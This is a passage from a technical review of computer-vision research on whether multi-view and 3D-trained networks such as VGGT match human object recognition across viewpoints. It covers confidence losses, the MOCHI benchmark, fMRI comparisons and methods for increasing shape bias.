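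VGGT can sometimes recover 3D structure without matching points between images. From a single photograph of an oil painting, it recovered the depth of the depicted scene, whereas DUSt3R produced a slightly distorted flat surface. A single photograph has no second view to match, so VGGT must also have learned to use cues such as perspective and shading. A good depth map from VGGT therefore doesn't prove that it has related several views to each other.

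### The depth loss and its confidence term

Bonnen and colleagues write VGGT's depth loss in a form equivalent to

L_depth = Σ [ ‖c ⊙ (d′ − d)‖ + ‖c ⊙ (∇d′ − ∇d)‖ − α log c ]

where d is the correct depth map, d′ the predicted one and c the predicted confidence. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the sum runs over the images. The first term penalises wrong depths. The second compares how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps surfaces smooth and edges sharp. The constant α sets the weight of the last term, which rewards confidence.

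Nobody supplies correct confidence values. The network learns them because confidence multiplies the error. For a pixel whose combined error is e, the loss is ce − α log c, which is lowest when

c = α / e

If α is 0.2, the best confidence is 4 for an error of 0.05 and 0.5 for an error of 0.4. Assigning a confidence of 4 to the larger error would raise the loss from 0.34 to 1.32. The network has no measure of its error after training, so it has to learn which image content usually leads to large errors.

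This explains why confidence falls where views don't match. When a surface appears in two images, the shift in its position between them determines its depth, so the expected error is small. The error is likely to be larger if the second image shows a different object, because the network then has only the cues in a single image. *Unposed Sparse Views Room Layout Reconstruction in the Age of Pretrain Model* (2025) treats high confidence in DUSt3R, whose loss has the same kind of confidence term, as a sign that two images are visually similar. Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT's confidence in this way to pick the odd one out in their comparison with people.

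However, confidence is an imperfect measure of correspondence. DUSt3R includes it because some pixels, such as those showing sky or translucent objects, have no well-defined position. A glass vase could therefore produce low confidence even when both images show it.

### Training with less supplied geometry

VGGT started from DINOv2, and all its later training depended on supplied depth maps and camera positions, so it is not self-supervised. These came from 17 datasets, which obtained them from depth sensors, computer-generated scenes, and structure from motion, a classical technique that computes camera positions by matching points across photographs.

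Wang and colleagues also tried a training signal that could work without such labels. Bundle adjustment projects the estimated 3D points back into each image and adjusts the points and cameras until the projected points land in the right places. The remaining mismatch can serve as a loss. Small experiments were promising, but each training step took about four times as long, so they left it out of VGGT.

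Its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), depends less on labels but still needs them. The network first trains on supplied geometry, then on 18 million unlabelled videos. In the video stage, two copies of the network receive the same frames with different colours, blurring, rotations, hidden patches and frame orders. One copy, the student, learns to reproduce the other's features, depths and camera positions. The other, the teacher, is a slowly changing average of the student's past versions. In a final stage, the network trains on supplied geometry again.

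Replacing a tenth of the training steps with this self-supervised task reduced the error in locating points from 0.073 to 0.070. The gain is small, and the teacher's answers still depend on the labels used in the first stage. Training on unlabelled videos helps the network give stable answers on more varied scenes, but there is no evidence here that it could have learned geometry from those videos alone. Klingner and colleagues' 2020 network came closer to doing so for street scenes, because it learned depth and camera movement by reconstructing neighbouring frames.

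Ordinary video can be labelled, but most of it has to be discarded. Wang and colleagues began with about 40 million clips. A vision-language model classified half of them as too difficult to reconstruct and another 40% as likely to give inaccurate results, for reasons such as too little parallax or too few distinctive textures. Only 800,000 remained after further checks, so most internet video apparently contains much less usable 3D information than its quantity suggests.

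More labelled data did steadily reduce the point error, from 0.275 with about 2,000 training sequences to 0.073 with 2 million. This fits Linsley and Serre's suggestion that 3D training has lacked data, but only for reconstructing scenes, because the experiment did not measure whether recognition improved.

### Making existing encoders consistent across views

Another approach keeps an encoder that already recognises objects well and corrects its main weakness in 3D, which is that it tends to represent the same point differently from different angles. *Multi-View Foundation Models* does this for DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and the segmentation model SAM. After each transformer block, it adds a layer that passes information between patches from different images. These layers initially contribute nothing, so training starts from the encoder's original behaviour. The model receives camera positions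 as the kind of ray coordinates used in light field networks.

The obvious loss would penalise any difference between the features of corresponding points, but a network could reduce that to zero by giving every point the same features. The method instead makes the network find the match. It compares a point's feature with those at every location in the second image, converts the similarities into probabilities p(u) over the locations u, and averages the locations accordingly:

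x̂ = Σ p(u) u,  loss = ‖x − x̂‖

where x is the correct location. A network that gave every point the same features would always choose the middle of the image and do badly. A second term in the loss keeps the new features close to the original ones.

Training DINOv2 on 230 indoor scenes reduced its average matching error from 0.103 to 0.025 in other scenes from the same collection, and from 0.140 to 0.078 in eight other datasets. CLIP, which was poor at matching in El Banani and colleagues' tests, improved from 0.151 to 0.030. Leaving out the camera positions made little difference, although training still needed known correspondences, which were obtained using structure from motion.

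*Multi-View Foundation Models* attributes its advantage over earlier methods to processing images together, but its figures suggest that the training loss matters more. Fine-tuning DINOv2 to find matches while processing each image alone reduced the error from 0.103 to 0.035. Sharing information between images reduced it further, to 0.026. Most of the improvement on these indoor scenes therefore didn't require a second image at test time. This matters for recognition because most recognition tests supply only one image.

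The fine-tuned features also describe surfaces more consistently. Researchers trained a small probe to predict which way each surface faces, using one set of directions for all views of an object. The share of predictions within 30° of the truth rose from 43% to 69%.

### Effects on recognition and robustness

Better matching came with worse recognition. The table compares DINOv2 with four fine-tuned versions. FiT3D and MEF are earlier methods for making features consistent across views. To measure recognition, the researchers gave each ImageNet photograph the label of the photographs with the most similar representations.

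| Encoder | Matching error, indoor scenes | Matching error, other datasets | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 62.5 |
| MEF | 0.098 | 0.123 | 51.7 |
| FiT3D | 0.086 | 0.138 | 48.7 |
| Splat and Distill | 0.088 | 0.127 | 56.3 |
| Multi-View Foundation Models | 0.025 | 0.078 | 58.0 |

All four methods reduced ImageNet accuracy, by between 4.5 and 13.8 points. The method with the best matching lost the least, so recognition doesn't decline in proportion to the gain in consistency. The loss seems to depend on how far training moves the encoder from its starting point. When the team removed the term that kept features close to the originals, matching improved slightly more, to 0.020, but the similarity to DINOv2's features fell from 0.94 to 0.11. *Multi-View Foundation Models* describes VGGT and Pi3 as extreme cases that gain accurate geometry but lose much of DINOv2's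 ability to classify.

These results may overstate the damage. Splat and Distill lost six points here but improved at segmentation, which also requires knowing what things are. The nearest-neighbour test depends on overall similarity between representations, and a trained linear probe might still find most of the information about categories. Training on a few hundred indoor scenes could also harm recognition of animals and vehicles, whatever the training task. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the same scenes without the matching loss would separate the two causes. 3D-Prior, which used ImageNet photographs and also stayed close to the original encoder, slightly improved recognition.

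*Multi-View Foundation Models* doesn't report shape bias or accuracy on corrupted or stylised photographs, so it doesn't show whether features that are consistent across views make an encoder rely more on shape. The networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet have a strong shape bias but don't match well across views, and an encoder that matches well may likewise lack a strong shape bias.

The benefit of multi-view training for robustness is clearer in robot control. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping*, built a controller on VGGT and tested it in simulation under conditions it had not trained on. When the cameras moved to new positions, it completed 86.0% of tasks, compared with 59.7% for the best rival, which used a vision-language model. Under changed lighting, its lead was only about four points, 92.1% against 87.9%. This pattern is consistent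 with geometric training, which should help most when the viewpoint changes, although the controllers also differed in other parts of their design.

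## Matching people at recognising objects across viewpoints

O'Connell and colleagues' light field networks matched people at recognising chairs and cars only after training on those categories. People can usually tell which two of three pictures show the same object even if they have never seen that kind of object before. VGGT and similar networks learn from whole scenes, with far more varied surfaces and viewpoints, so they might do better on unfamiliar objects.

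### The MOCHI benchmark

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a large test of this ability. In its odd-one-out task, an observer sees two views of one object and one view of another, and picks the image that doesn't belong. A second version uses O'Connell and colleagues' matching task, in which the observer chooses between two images. MOCHI has more than 2,000 sets of images, and over 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

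The images come from four sources:

- Colour photographs of familiar objects and of "greebles", artificial figures invented for psychology experiments. In low-similarity trials, simple features such as colour or texture probably distinguish the objects. In high-similarity trials, people probably have to compare how the parts fit together in 3D.
- Greyscale animals, chairs, planes and faces on random backgrounds, such as a chair floating above a mountain range.
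- ShapeNet objects without surface textures, drawn from random directions. Both objects in a trial belong to the same class.
- Abstract shapes generated by software.

Guessing gives 33% in the odd-one-out task and 50% in the second version, so the researchers put both on one scale:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Normalised accuracy is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect observer. People averaged 78%, which corresponds to about 85% correct with three images to choose from. The table shows the networks' normalised accuracy.

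| Network | Base size | Large | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 33 | 40 | 44 |
| CLIP | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Masked autoencoder | −4 | −5 | −6 |

The largest DINOv2 has about thirteen times as many parameters as the base version, but closed only a quarter of the gap between that version and people. The researchers also helped the networks by training a simple classifier for each trial. The classifier learned from other trials of the same kind which differences between two representations indicate different objects. This worked better than picking the image with the least similar representation. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still suit DINOv2 better than masked autoencoders.

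DINOv2 did nearly as well as people on some kinds of image, including the greyscale animals and planes and the low-similarity photographs. On high-similarity photographs of familiar objects, it performed at chance, while people still did fairly well.

People in the study also took longer on trials that DINOv2 got wrong. Earlier experiments found that people do only about as well as networks when they see such images for less than a tenth of a second. People with damage to the brain structures that combine successive glimpses also perform at about that level. Eye tracking showed that different people looked at much the same parts of each object, but DINOv2's attention predicted those places no better than chance. Bonnen and colleagues therefore suggested that people do better because they can look at several parts of an object in turn and combine what they see.

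### Texture and 3D shape in a smaller test

MOCHI's average combines trials that need 3D shape with trials that may not. *Evaluating the perceptual alignment between generative visual models and human observers* (Bonnen, Peterlinz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of trial directly. Each trial had four images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the raw percentage correct.

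| Observer | Familiar objects, texture | Abstract objects, texture | Familiar objects, 3D shape | Abstract objects, 3D shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 93 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2 | 89 | 89 | 34 | 29 |

DINOv2 was nearly as good as people at picking the odd image out of four when texture was enough to identify it, but close to guessing when texture was not enough. Since it could do the task using texture, its difficulty was with comparing shapes.

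The study also tested the Large Reconstruction Model (LRM), which builds a 3D model of an object from one image. For each pair of images, software built a model from the first, searched for the camera position that best reproduced the second, and compared the view from that position with the second image. The image that matched the others worst counted as LRM's answer. LRM did well on the texture trials but failed on the same shape trials as DINOv2, which it uses as its encoder. The study tried several ways of comparing the images, and none brought LRM up to human accuracy.

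A network can therefore produce complete 3D objects and still be poor at recognising a shape from another side. The cause could be errors in the 3D models LRM produces or in the search for the camera position, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### How VGGT picks the odd one out

In 2026, Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT on images from MOCHI without training it further or fitting a classifier to its output. They used the confidence values that VGGT predicts along with depth. These values should be higher when two images show the same surfaces.

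Suppose images 1 and 2 show one chair from two sides, and image 3 shows a different chair. VGGT processes the images two at a time, and the score for each pair is its average confidence over all pixels. Imagine that these scores are:

- images 1 and 2: 3.4
- images 1 and 3: 2.1
- images 2 and 3: 1.9

Each image belongs to two pairs, and the average confidence of those pairs is 2.75 for image 1, 2.65 for image 2 and 2.0 for image 3. Image 3 has the lowest average, so it is the answer. This is always the image left out of the pair with the highest confidence. VGGT therefore doesn't have to detect that two chairs are different, as long as its confidence is highest for the matching pair.

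Averaged over 21 kinds of trial, VGGT's normalised accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for people and 28.5% for DINOv2-Large, VGGT's encoder. The human data came from more than 300 people. VGGT also scored close to people on most of the individual kinds of trial, including those with greebles and other abstract shapes.

The difference in accuracy between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1 point in people's favour to 9 points in VGGT's. VGGT could therefore be clearly better than the average participant but is unlikely to be much worse, which is good evidence that it reaches human accuracy on these images.

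The researchers apparently left out MOCHI's set of greyscale objects on random backgrounds, since none of the trial types named in the study come from it. Including it could have narrowed the gap between the networks, because DINOv2 did well on parts of it and the unrelated backgrounds might lower VGGT's confidence even when the objects match.

### What the comparison with DINOv2 shows

Some of VGGT's lead of more than 54 points over its own encoder, DINOv2, may come from processing both images at once rather than from multi-view training. VGGT processed the two images together and could compare them part by part, whereas DINOv2 processed each image alone and the researchers then compared the results.

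How the answer is read out also matters. The same DINOv2-Large scored 40% in the 2024 study, which used a trained classifier and a somewhat different selection of images, but that is still far below VGGT's score. A fairer comparison would match individual patches of DINOv2's features between images, although its poor matching across wide angles suggests it would still fall well short.

VGGT's internal features provide better evidence that its later training matters. Multi-view training added 24 main layers after the DINOv2 encoder. Bonnen and colleagues found that representations of matching objects grew more similar through these layers, while those of different objects grew less similar. Much of VGGT's ability to match objects therefore appears to come from the added layers.

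However, multi-view training doesn't guarantee human-level accuracy. The researchers also tested DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, and none matched people. Pi3 estimates depth on ETH3D more accurately than VGGT, so better depth estimation doesn't necessarily lead to better recognition across viewpoints. The four networks differ in their data, losses and architectures, and the study doesn't show which difference matters.

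### Whether VGGT had seen similar objects

VGGT may have succeeded partly because it trained on similar objects, as the light field networks did. Wang and colleagues don't list ShapeNet, the source of many MOCHI objects, among the training datasets. But they do list CO3Dv2 and WildRGB, which show everyday objects from many sides, and a collection of artist-made 3D objects similar to the public collection Objaverse, so VGGT's training data probably included many chairs and cars shown from all directions.

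People have also seen many chairs and cars, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But VGGT's results on familiar objects can't show that it generalises to new kinds. The abstract shapes are better evidence, and VGGT matched people on those too. The artist-made collection could contain some similar shapes, but these are unlikely to explain VGGT's success on both greebles and software-generated objects.

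VGGT has no built-in assumptions about objects, but some of its training datasets focus on them. Retraining it only on rooms and streets would show whether it needs those datasets to match human accuracy.

### Whether VGGT finds the same trials difficult

To find out whether the same trials are hard for VGGT and people, Bonnen and colleagues calculated a confidence margin for each trial. In the chair example, the margin is 3.4 minus the average of 2.1 and 1.9, or 1.4. They sorted the trials by margin into 30 groups. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the 30 groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

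They also looked for a counterpart to human reaction time. VGGT's "solution layer" for a trial was the earliest layer at which comparing its features gave the right answer, provided every later layer did too. People responded more slowly on trials that VGGT solved at later layers, taking about 31 milliseconds longer per layer. Average response times ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds, and the correlation between solution layer and response time across groups of trials was 0.80.

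Both correlations are between group averages. They are much higher than correlations across single trials would be, because averaging cancels most of the variation that VGGT fails to predict. One correlation in the study does seem to come from single trials. After controlling for VGGT's confidence, solution layer and reaction time had a correlation of 0.159, so the solution layer accounted for only about 2.5% (0.159 squared) of the remaining variation in reaction times.

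Averaging trials within groups can make a weak correlation much stronger. The p-value reported for the correlation of 0.159 implies about 1,500 trials. If these were divided evenly into 19 groups, the number implied by the reaction-time statistics, each group would contain about 80 trials. A correlation of 0.16 across single trials would then become about 0.8 across the group averages. The reported 0.80 is therefore compatible with a weak single-trial relationship, although the true single-trial correlation may be higher than 0.16, because controlling for confidence removes anything that confidence and solution layer both predict.

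Even a strong relationship wouldn't show that VGGT and people solve the task in the same way. In the 2024 study, Bonnen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the largest DINOv2 model had a correlation of 0.35 with human accuracy across single trials, and −0.29 with human reaction times. The model's normalised accuracy was little more than half of people's, so a network's accuracy can partly track which trials are hard for people even when it performs much worse on them. The 2026 study doesn't report the corresponding single-trial correlation between VGGT and human accuracy.

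The paper also does not report VGGT's error consistency with individual people. VGGT gives a right or wrong answer on every trial, so researchers could calculate this from the existing data. Until they do, the evidence that VGGT makes human-like errors is much weaker than the evidence that it matches human accuracy.

Bonnen and colleagues caution that the correlation with people's reaction times may come from the difficulty of the trials and not from a shared method. People's times depend on a sequence of eye movements, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass, with the whole image equally sharp. VGGT's success also shows that the task doesn't require eye movements or extra time, even if people depend on both.

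### Whether the task requires shape

VGGT's attention maps suggest that it compares objects by finding corresponding parts, though the evidence comes from hand-picked examples. Bonnen and colleagues chose points on an object in one image and mapped VGGT's attention from each point to the other image. In the first layer, the maps hardly differed from point to point. By layer 15, attention from a point on a chair went to the same part of the chair in the matching view, but was scattered when the other image showed a different chair.

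Matching views of an object could involve less than recognising its whole shape. If two views share some of the same surface, a network can link them through one distinctive corner or curve without representing how the rest of the object fits together. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that VGGT contains the information needed for this. Its frozen features reveal "co-visibility", meaning whether two images show some of the same surface.

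The test used pairs of computer-rendered views of building interiors. A method's score was the number of pairs it correctly marked as overlapping, divided by the number that overlapped, were marked as overlapping, or both. If ten pairs overlap and a method marks ten, eight of them correctly, it scores 8/12, or 0.67. Comparing VGGT's features directly scored 0.50 on one of two collections, about the same as some methods trained for the task. Training a small network on top of the frozen features raised the score to 0.85, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024.

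The trained version of VGGT scored 0.74 when it processed all the views of a scene together, and human annotators scored 0.72. The human score is only a rough guide because the rendered images contained visible flaws.

The trained network relied almost entirely on VGGT's later layers. It consistently used layer 17 to reject pairs with no overlap, and its score fell from about 0.85 to 0.30 when it could use only the first 12 layers. Bonnen and colleagues' attention maps also began to distinguish matching objects from different ones in the middle of the network, so the two studies are consistent. However, Ziliotto and colleagues note that their evidence about particular layers is correlational, and they tested only indoor scenes.

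Most MOCHI trials probably have enough overlap between views for such a strategy. For a ball seen from far away, two views θ degrees apart share (180 − θ)/180 of their visible surface. Random directions are 90° apart on average, so two views typically share about half. Only a quarter of random pairs are more than 120° apart and share less than a third. Real objects are less regular than balls, and the researchers may not have selected trials at random, so this is only a rough estimate.

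VGGT still appears to use some shape information. Many MOCHI objects have no surface texture, so matching their parts requires using edges, shading or curvature. In an example from Wang and colleagues, VGGT even recovered a scene from two photographs that didn't overlap. It is not yet known whether VGGT uses the whole shape, including how the parts are arranged, or only enough local shape to find a match.

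Researchers could test this with the ShapeNet objects, whose 3D models make it possible to calculate how much surface two views share. If VGGT relies on overlap, its accuracy should fall faster than people's as the shared surface shrinks. Another test could use objects that have the same parts arranged differently. A network that only matches local parts should often mistake them for the same object, as earlier networks did with rearranged line figures.

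Other work also casts doubt on VGGT's confidence as a general test of whether two images match. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested reconstruction networks on sets of images that no single scene could produce. Some sets mixed views of different places, others repeated one image, and others consisted of random noise. VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and the similar network Fast3R could still produce dense 3D structure from these sets, and false evidence that the images supported one another.

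The team also compared automatic measures of 3D consistency with human judgements. One measure, MEt3R, uses the networks DUSt3R or MASt3R. Others use COLMAP, a classical program that rejects unreliable matches and can fail to produce a reconstruction. The COLMAP-based measures correlated with human judgements up to four times as strongly as MEt3R did. This comparison doesn't test VGGT's confidence values directly, but it shows that networks of this kind can be unreliable for assessing whether a set of images is consistent.

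VGGT seems to contain the information needed to reject unrelated images. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) uses attention and feature similarity in VGGT's final layer to remove images that don't belong to a scene. VGGT can therefore output a plausible reconstruction of unrelated images even though its features distinguish them.

The odd-one-out task largely avoids this problem because one pair always matches, and VGGT only has to be most confident about that pair. A harder test would show just two images and ask whether they contain the same object. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler gave people that task in 1971 and found that their response time rose steadily with the angle between the views. For this task, VGGT would need a fixed confidence threshold that worked for every kind of object, and the MOCHI results don't show that one exists.

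### Whether the match extends to the brain

A network could match people's choices without processing images as the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks, including VGGT, with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. fMRI measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. The study covered 19 regions of the visual cortex.

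For the first measure, linear predictivity, the researchers predicted the activity in each brain region from a weighted sum of a network's features, as in the comparisons with monkeys' neurons. They divided each score by how well one person's brain activity predicted another's. A score of 1 means that the network predicts a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity does.

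The table gives results for four regions. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, FFC responds strongly to faces, MST responds to motion, and LO1 is one of several areas involved in processing objects.

| Network | V1 | FFC | MST | LO1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant version | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
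| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.12 |

VGGT's scores ranged from 0.67 in MST to 1.27 in LO1, and exceeded 1 in at least seven regions. But a CLIP network trained on captioned photographs had similar scores, so VGGT's scores are not evidence that multi-view training makes a network more like the brain. A score above 1 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the standard of comparison is one person's scans, which are noisy. The average of the other nine people's scans predicted each person's activity substantially better.

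The second measure is stricter because it allows no fitting of weights. It correlates how much the network's responses differ between each pair of videos with how much the brain's responses differ. On the same scale, where 1 is the match between two people, VGGT scored 0.39 in V1 and 0.59 in IPS1, a region towards the top of the brain, and didn't reach 1 in any region.

Höfling and colleagues then added a test of how each region relates to the others. One person's V1 predicts another's V1 well, neighbouring areas somewhat less well, and distant areas in its own characteristic way. A network layer that truly resembled V1 should show the same pattern across regions. If M measures the match between two sets of responses, the pattern for a layer is

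[M(layer, region 1), M(layer, region 2), …, M(layer, region 19)]

The final score is the correlation between this pattern and that of a human brain region. Patterns from different people agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.68 to 0.91 depending on the region. No network, including VGGT, matched the human patterns as closely. V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores on the first two measures, but matched the patterns of most regions poorly. A network can therefore be useful for predicting brain activity without being organised like the visual cortex.

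The study is a limited test of the claims about VGGT. Participants watched videos and did not compare objects across viewpoints, so the scans may not include the brain activity that matters most for MOCHI. VGGT processed each video as a whole, but the researchers averaged its features over time, which could remove information about how the views relate. They also didn't test DINOv2, so the results can't show how much of VGGT's match with the brain came from its encoder.

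The study also allows a more controlled comparison of training tasks, because it included 26 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same four million images of indoor scenes, each for a different task. In all 19 brain regions, the network trained to classify objects predicted activity better than the one trained to estimate straight-line distance. In the motion-sensitive area MT, the object classifier explained 13% of the variation in activity, compared with 9% for the network trained on distance, 5% for matching points and 4% for estimating camera movement. These scores are all low, and the networks date from 2018. Still, with the same images and architecture, learning a 3D task did not make a network a better model of the visual cortex than learning to classify objects.

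## Other ways to make networks rely on shape

If a network can learn to rely on shape from flat photographs, it doesn't need depth, motion or extra views to do so. Those signals could still help with things networks learn poorly from photographs, such as matching an object across wide changes of view. Researchers have tried several methods that use no 3D signal, and some produce a very strong shape bias.

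### Repainted photographs and human importance maps

Training on Stylized-ImageNet's repainted photographs gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 81% but made it less accurate on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recovered the accuracy by training on both kinds, then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones. This network scored 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the standard ResNet-50. It was also better at detecting objects in the PASCAL photographs, scoring 75.1 compared with the standard network's 70.7. The network trained only on repainted photographs scored 70.6, so a strong shape bias evidently did not improve detection by itself.

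Adding repainted images did almost nothing for error consistency, however, in the comparison of ResNet-50s that included VITO.

Another method, Harmonization, leaves the photographs unchanged and adds a loss term, which Linsley and colleagues used to steer networks towards the regions people had marked as important. This term penalises a network for relying on a watermark even when it names the object correctly. Harmonized networks also responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way.

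These results concern which regions a network uses, but a region contains both shape and texture. If people mark a cat's face as important, a network can match their map by relying on the fur. Agreement with the maps is therefore weak evidence of shape bias.

### Imitating an infant's developing eyesight

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their sight improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training photographs, a method they call the developmental visual diet. The network has a simulated age, which in one main version increases by two months with each pass through the photographs. All test images are sharp and in full colour.

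Blurring imitates poor acuity, and mixing each picture with a grey copy imitates weak colour vision. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the software splits the picture into spatial frequencies, which are patterns of broad and fine stripes that add up to the image. It then deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, where 1 is the highest level. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. For example, if λ is 50 and C rises from 0 at the start to 0.5 at 100 months, the threshold falls to a quarter of its starting value.

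Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34, and the settings that most favoured shape raised it to 0.90, within the human range. Milder settings gave 0.70 and raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while compromise settings gave 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

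Contrast mattered most. A network whose training images changed only in contrast scored 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three changes together and 0.41 for blur alone. Adding the colour change to blur raised the score only to 0.44. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong, broad patterns in a picture carry the overall layout of objects, while weak patterns look mostly like texture. Colour mattered much more for Pandey and colleagues' virtual chicks, but that experiment pitted shape against colour rather than texture.

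The order of the images also mattered. Shape bias was lower when the team used the same alterations but shuffled the simulated ages, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on more varied images.

The method also helped on IllusionBench, a test that does not use style transfer. In its images, the contents of a scene together form a hidden shape. The most shape-biased network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred images.

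Robustness also improved. Under the strongest noise, blur and weather effects, accuracy was about twice that of ordinary networks. Under the strongest FGSM attack it rose from 17% to 40%, and under PGD from 11% to 39%. The gain on blurred images is the least surprising, because the training images were blurred. As blur increased, accuracy fell at roughly the same rate as people's. Similar amounts of blur therefore impair the network and people, though they may not fail on the same images.

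### Blurring images at test time

Wolff and colleagues obtained a human level of shape bias from OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 without further training, by removing fine detail from the test images. Each row of the table uses the same network. The averages for people are 0.96, 0.43 and 0.72.

| Test images | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
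| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Filter fitted to human answers | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The last row probably overstates how well such a filter would do on new images, because the team fitted the filter to the same images they used for scoring. The filter is still informative, because the fitting procedure could have kept any mixture of coarse and fine detail and it kept mostly coarse detail. Blurring also raised shape bias and error consistency in almost all the other models the team tested.

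Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. This may explain its human-like scores more simply than its training to generate images does. OpenCLIP, which cannot generate images, had higher error consistency than Imagen when its pictures were shrunk in the same way. Generative training might still help, but Imagen's scores are no longer good evidence that it does.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it matches what the human participants could see. In those experiments, each small image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and people see fine detail poorly in such a short time. The amount of blur that gave the highest error consistency roughly matched published measurements of human sensitivity at that duration. When the team used the measured sensitivity curve as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, almost as high as with the best blur.

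Part of the gap between networks and people may therefore come from viewing conditions rather than different methods of recognition. This explanation applies to brief viewing, and the team did not test longer exposures, which let people see finer detail.

Blurring also brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to the human average, which allows higher error consistency. That can't fully explain the result, because Imagen's accuracy is nearly the same as people's but its error consistency is lower.

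The result complicates claims that 3D training makes networks more human-like. A network may agree better with people only because it receives smaller or blurrier images than the network it is compared with. An easy control would be to blur the comparison network's test images. But training on blurred images does not seem to have the same effect. Wolff and colleagues report that networks trained on blurred images in an earlier study had an error consistency well below 0.2.

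### Mixing classification with generation

Imagen differs from most classifiers in architecture, size and training data as well as training task. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the task, using joint energy-based models, which are classifiers that also learn which images are likely.

A classifier gives each class y a score f_y(x) for an image x and turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A joint energy-based model also uses their overall level, and higher scores mean that the image looks more like a real one:

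p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_k(x)),  p(x) ∝ Σ exp(f_k(x))

Here k runs over all the classes. Training maximises a weighted sum:

objective = (1 − α) × log p(y|x) + α × log p(x)

The team rescaled the second term during training so that both terms had comparable influence. With α = 0 the network learns only to name objects, and with α = 1 it learns only which images are likely. The team estimated the second term by repeatedly comparing real images with images the network generated.

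Six tests measured how well eleven networks with different values of α agreed with people. On every test, a mixture did best, with α between 0.3 and 0.8. Shape bias rose steadily with α and was close to 0.7 in the best mixtures. Error consistency was highest for mixtures but stayed below Imagen's. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was best at α = 0.3.

The poor results at α = 1 on tests that involve naming objects mean little, because that network never learned to name them. The difference between α = 0 and the mixtures is more informative. In the ImageNet experiments, the α = 0 network and the mixtures received the same compressed pictures. The compression could have removed detail, as shrinking does, but it doesn't explain why the mixtures did better. Generative training can therefore raise shape bias, although it isn't needed to explain Imagen's score.

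It may work partly by suppressing fine detail. Chang Ortega and colleagues adjusted cue-conflict images step by step to increase their likelihood under each network. For networks with α of 0.3 or more, these adjustments weakened fine texture, preserved the overall form and raised shape bias further.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

The shape-bias score ignores accuracy, so it can rise while a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues showed this by progressively reducing the precision of the numbers stored in trained ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks became worse at recognising photographs, but their shape bias rose.

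A network's shape bias also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. When CNNs trained on ImageNet could give any of their 1,000 labels, their first choice matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only among the test's categories, it matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Calculated from these averages, the networks' shape bias is 16% with all 1,000 labels and 40% with only the test's categories.

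Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly, either. The "texture" of a bottle in the 2018 experiment was a picture of many bottles side by side, so it contained bottle outlines. Kim and colleagues checked whether the categories that networks recognised easily in cue-conflict images were also easy for them to recognise from silhouettes or edge drawings. Success with the shape cue correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the cue seems to carry local contours better than whole outlines. Success with the texture cue also correlated with success on the shape tests, which suggests that it contained some shape information.

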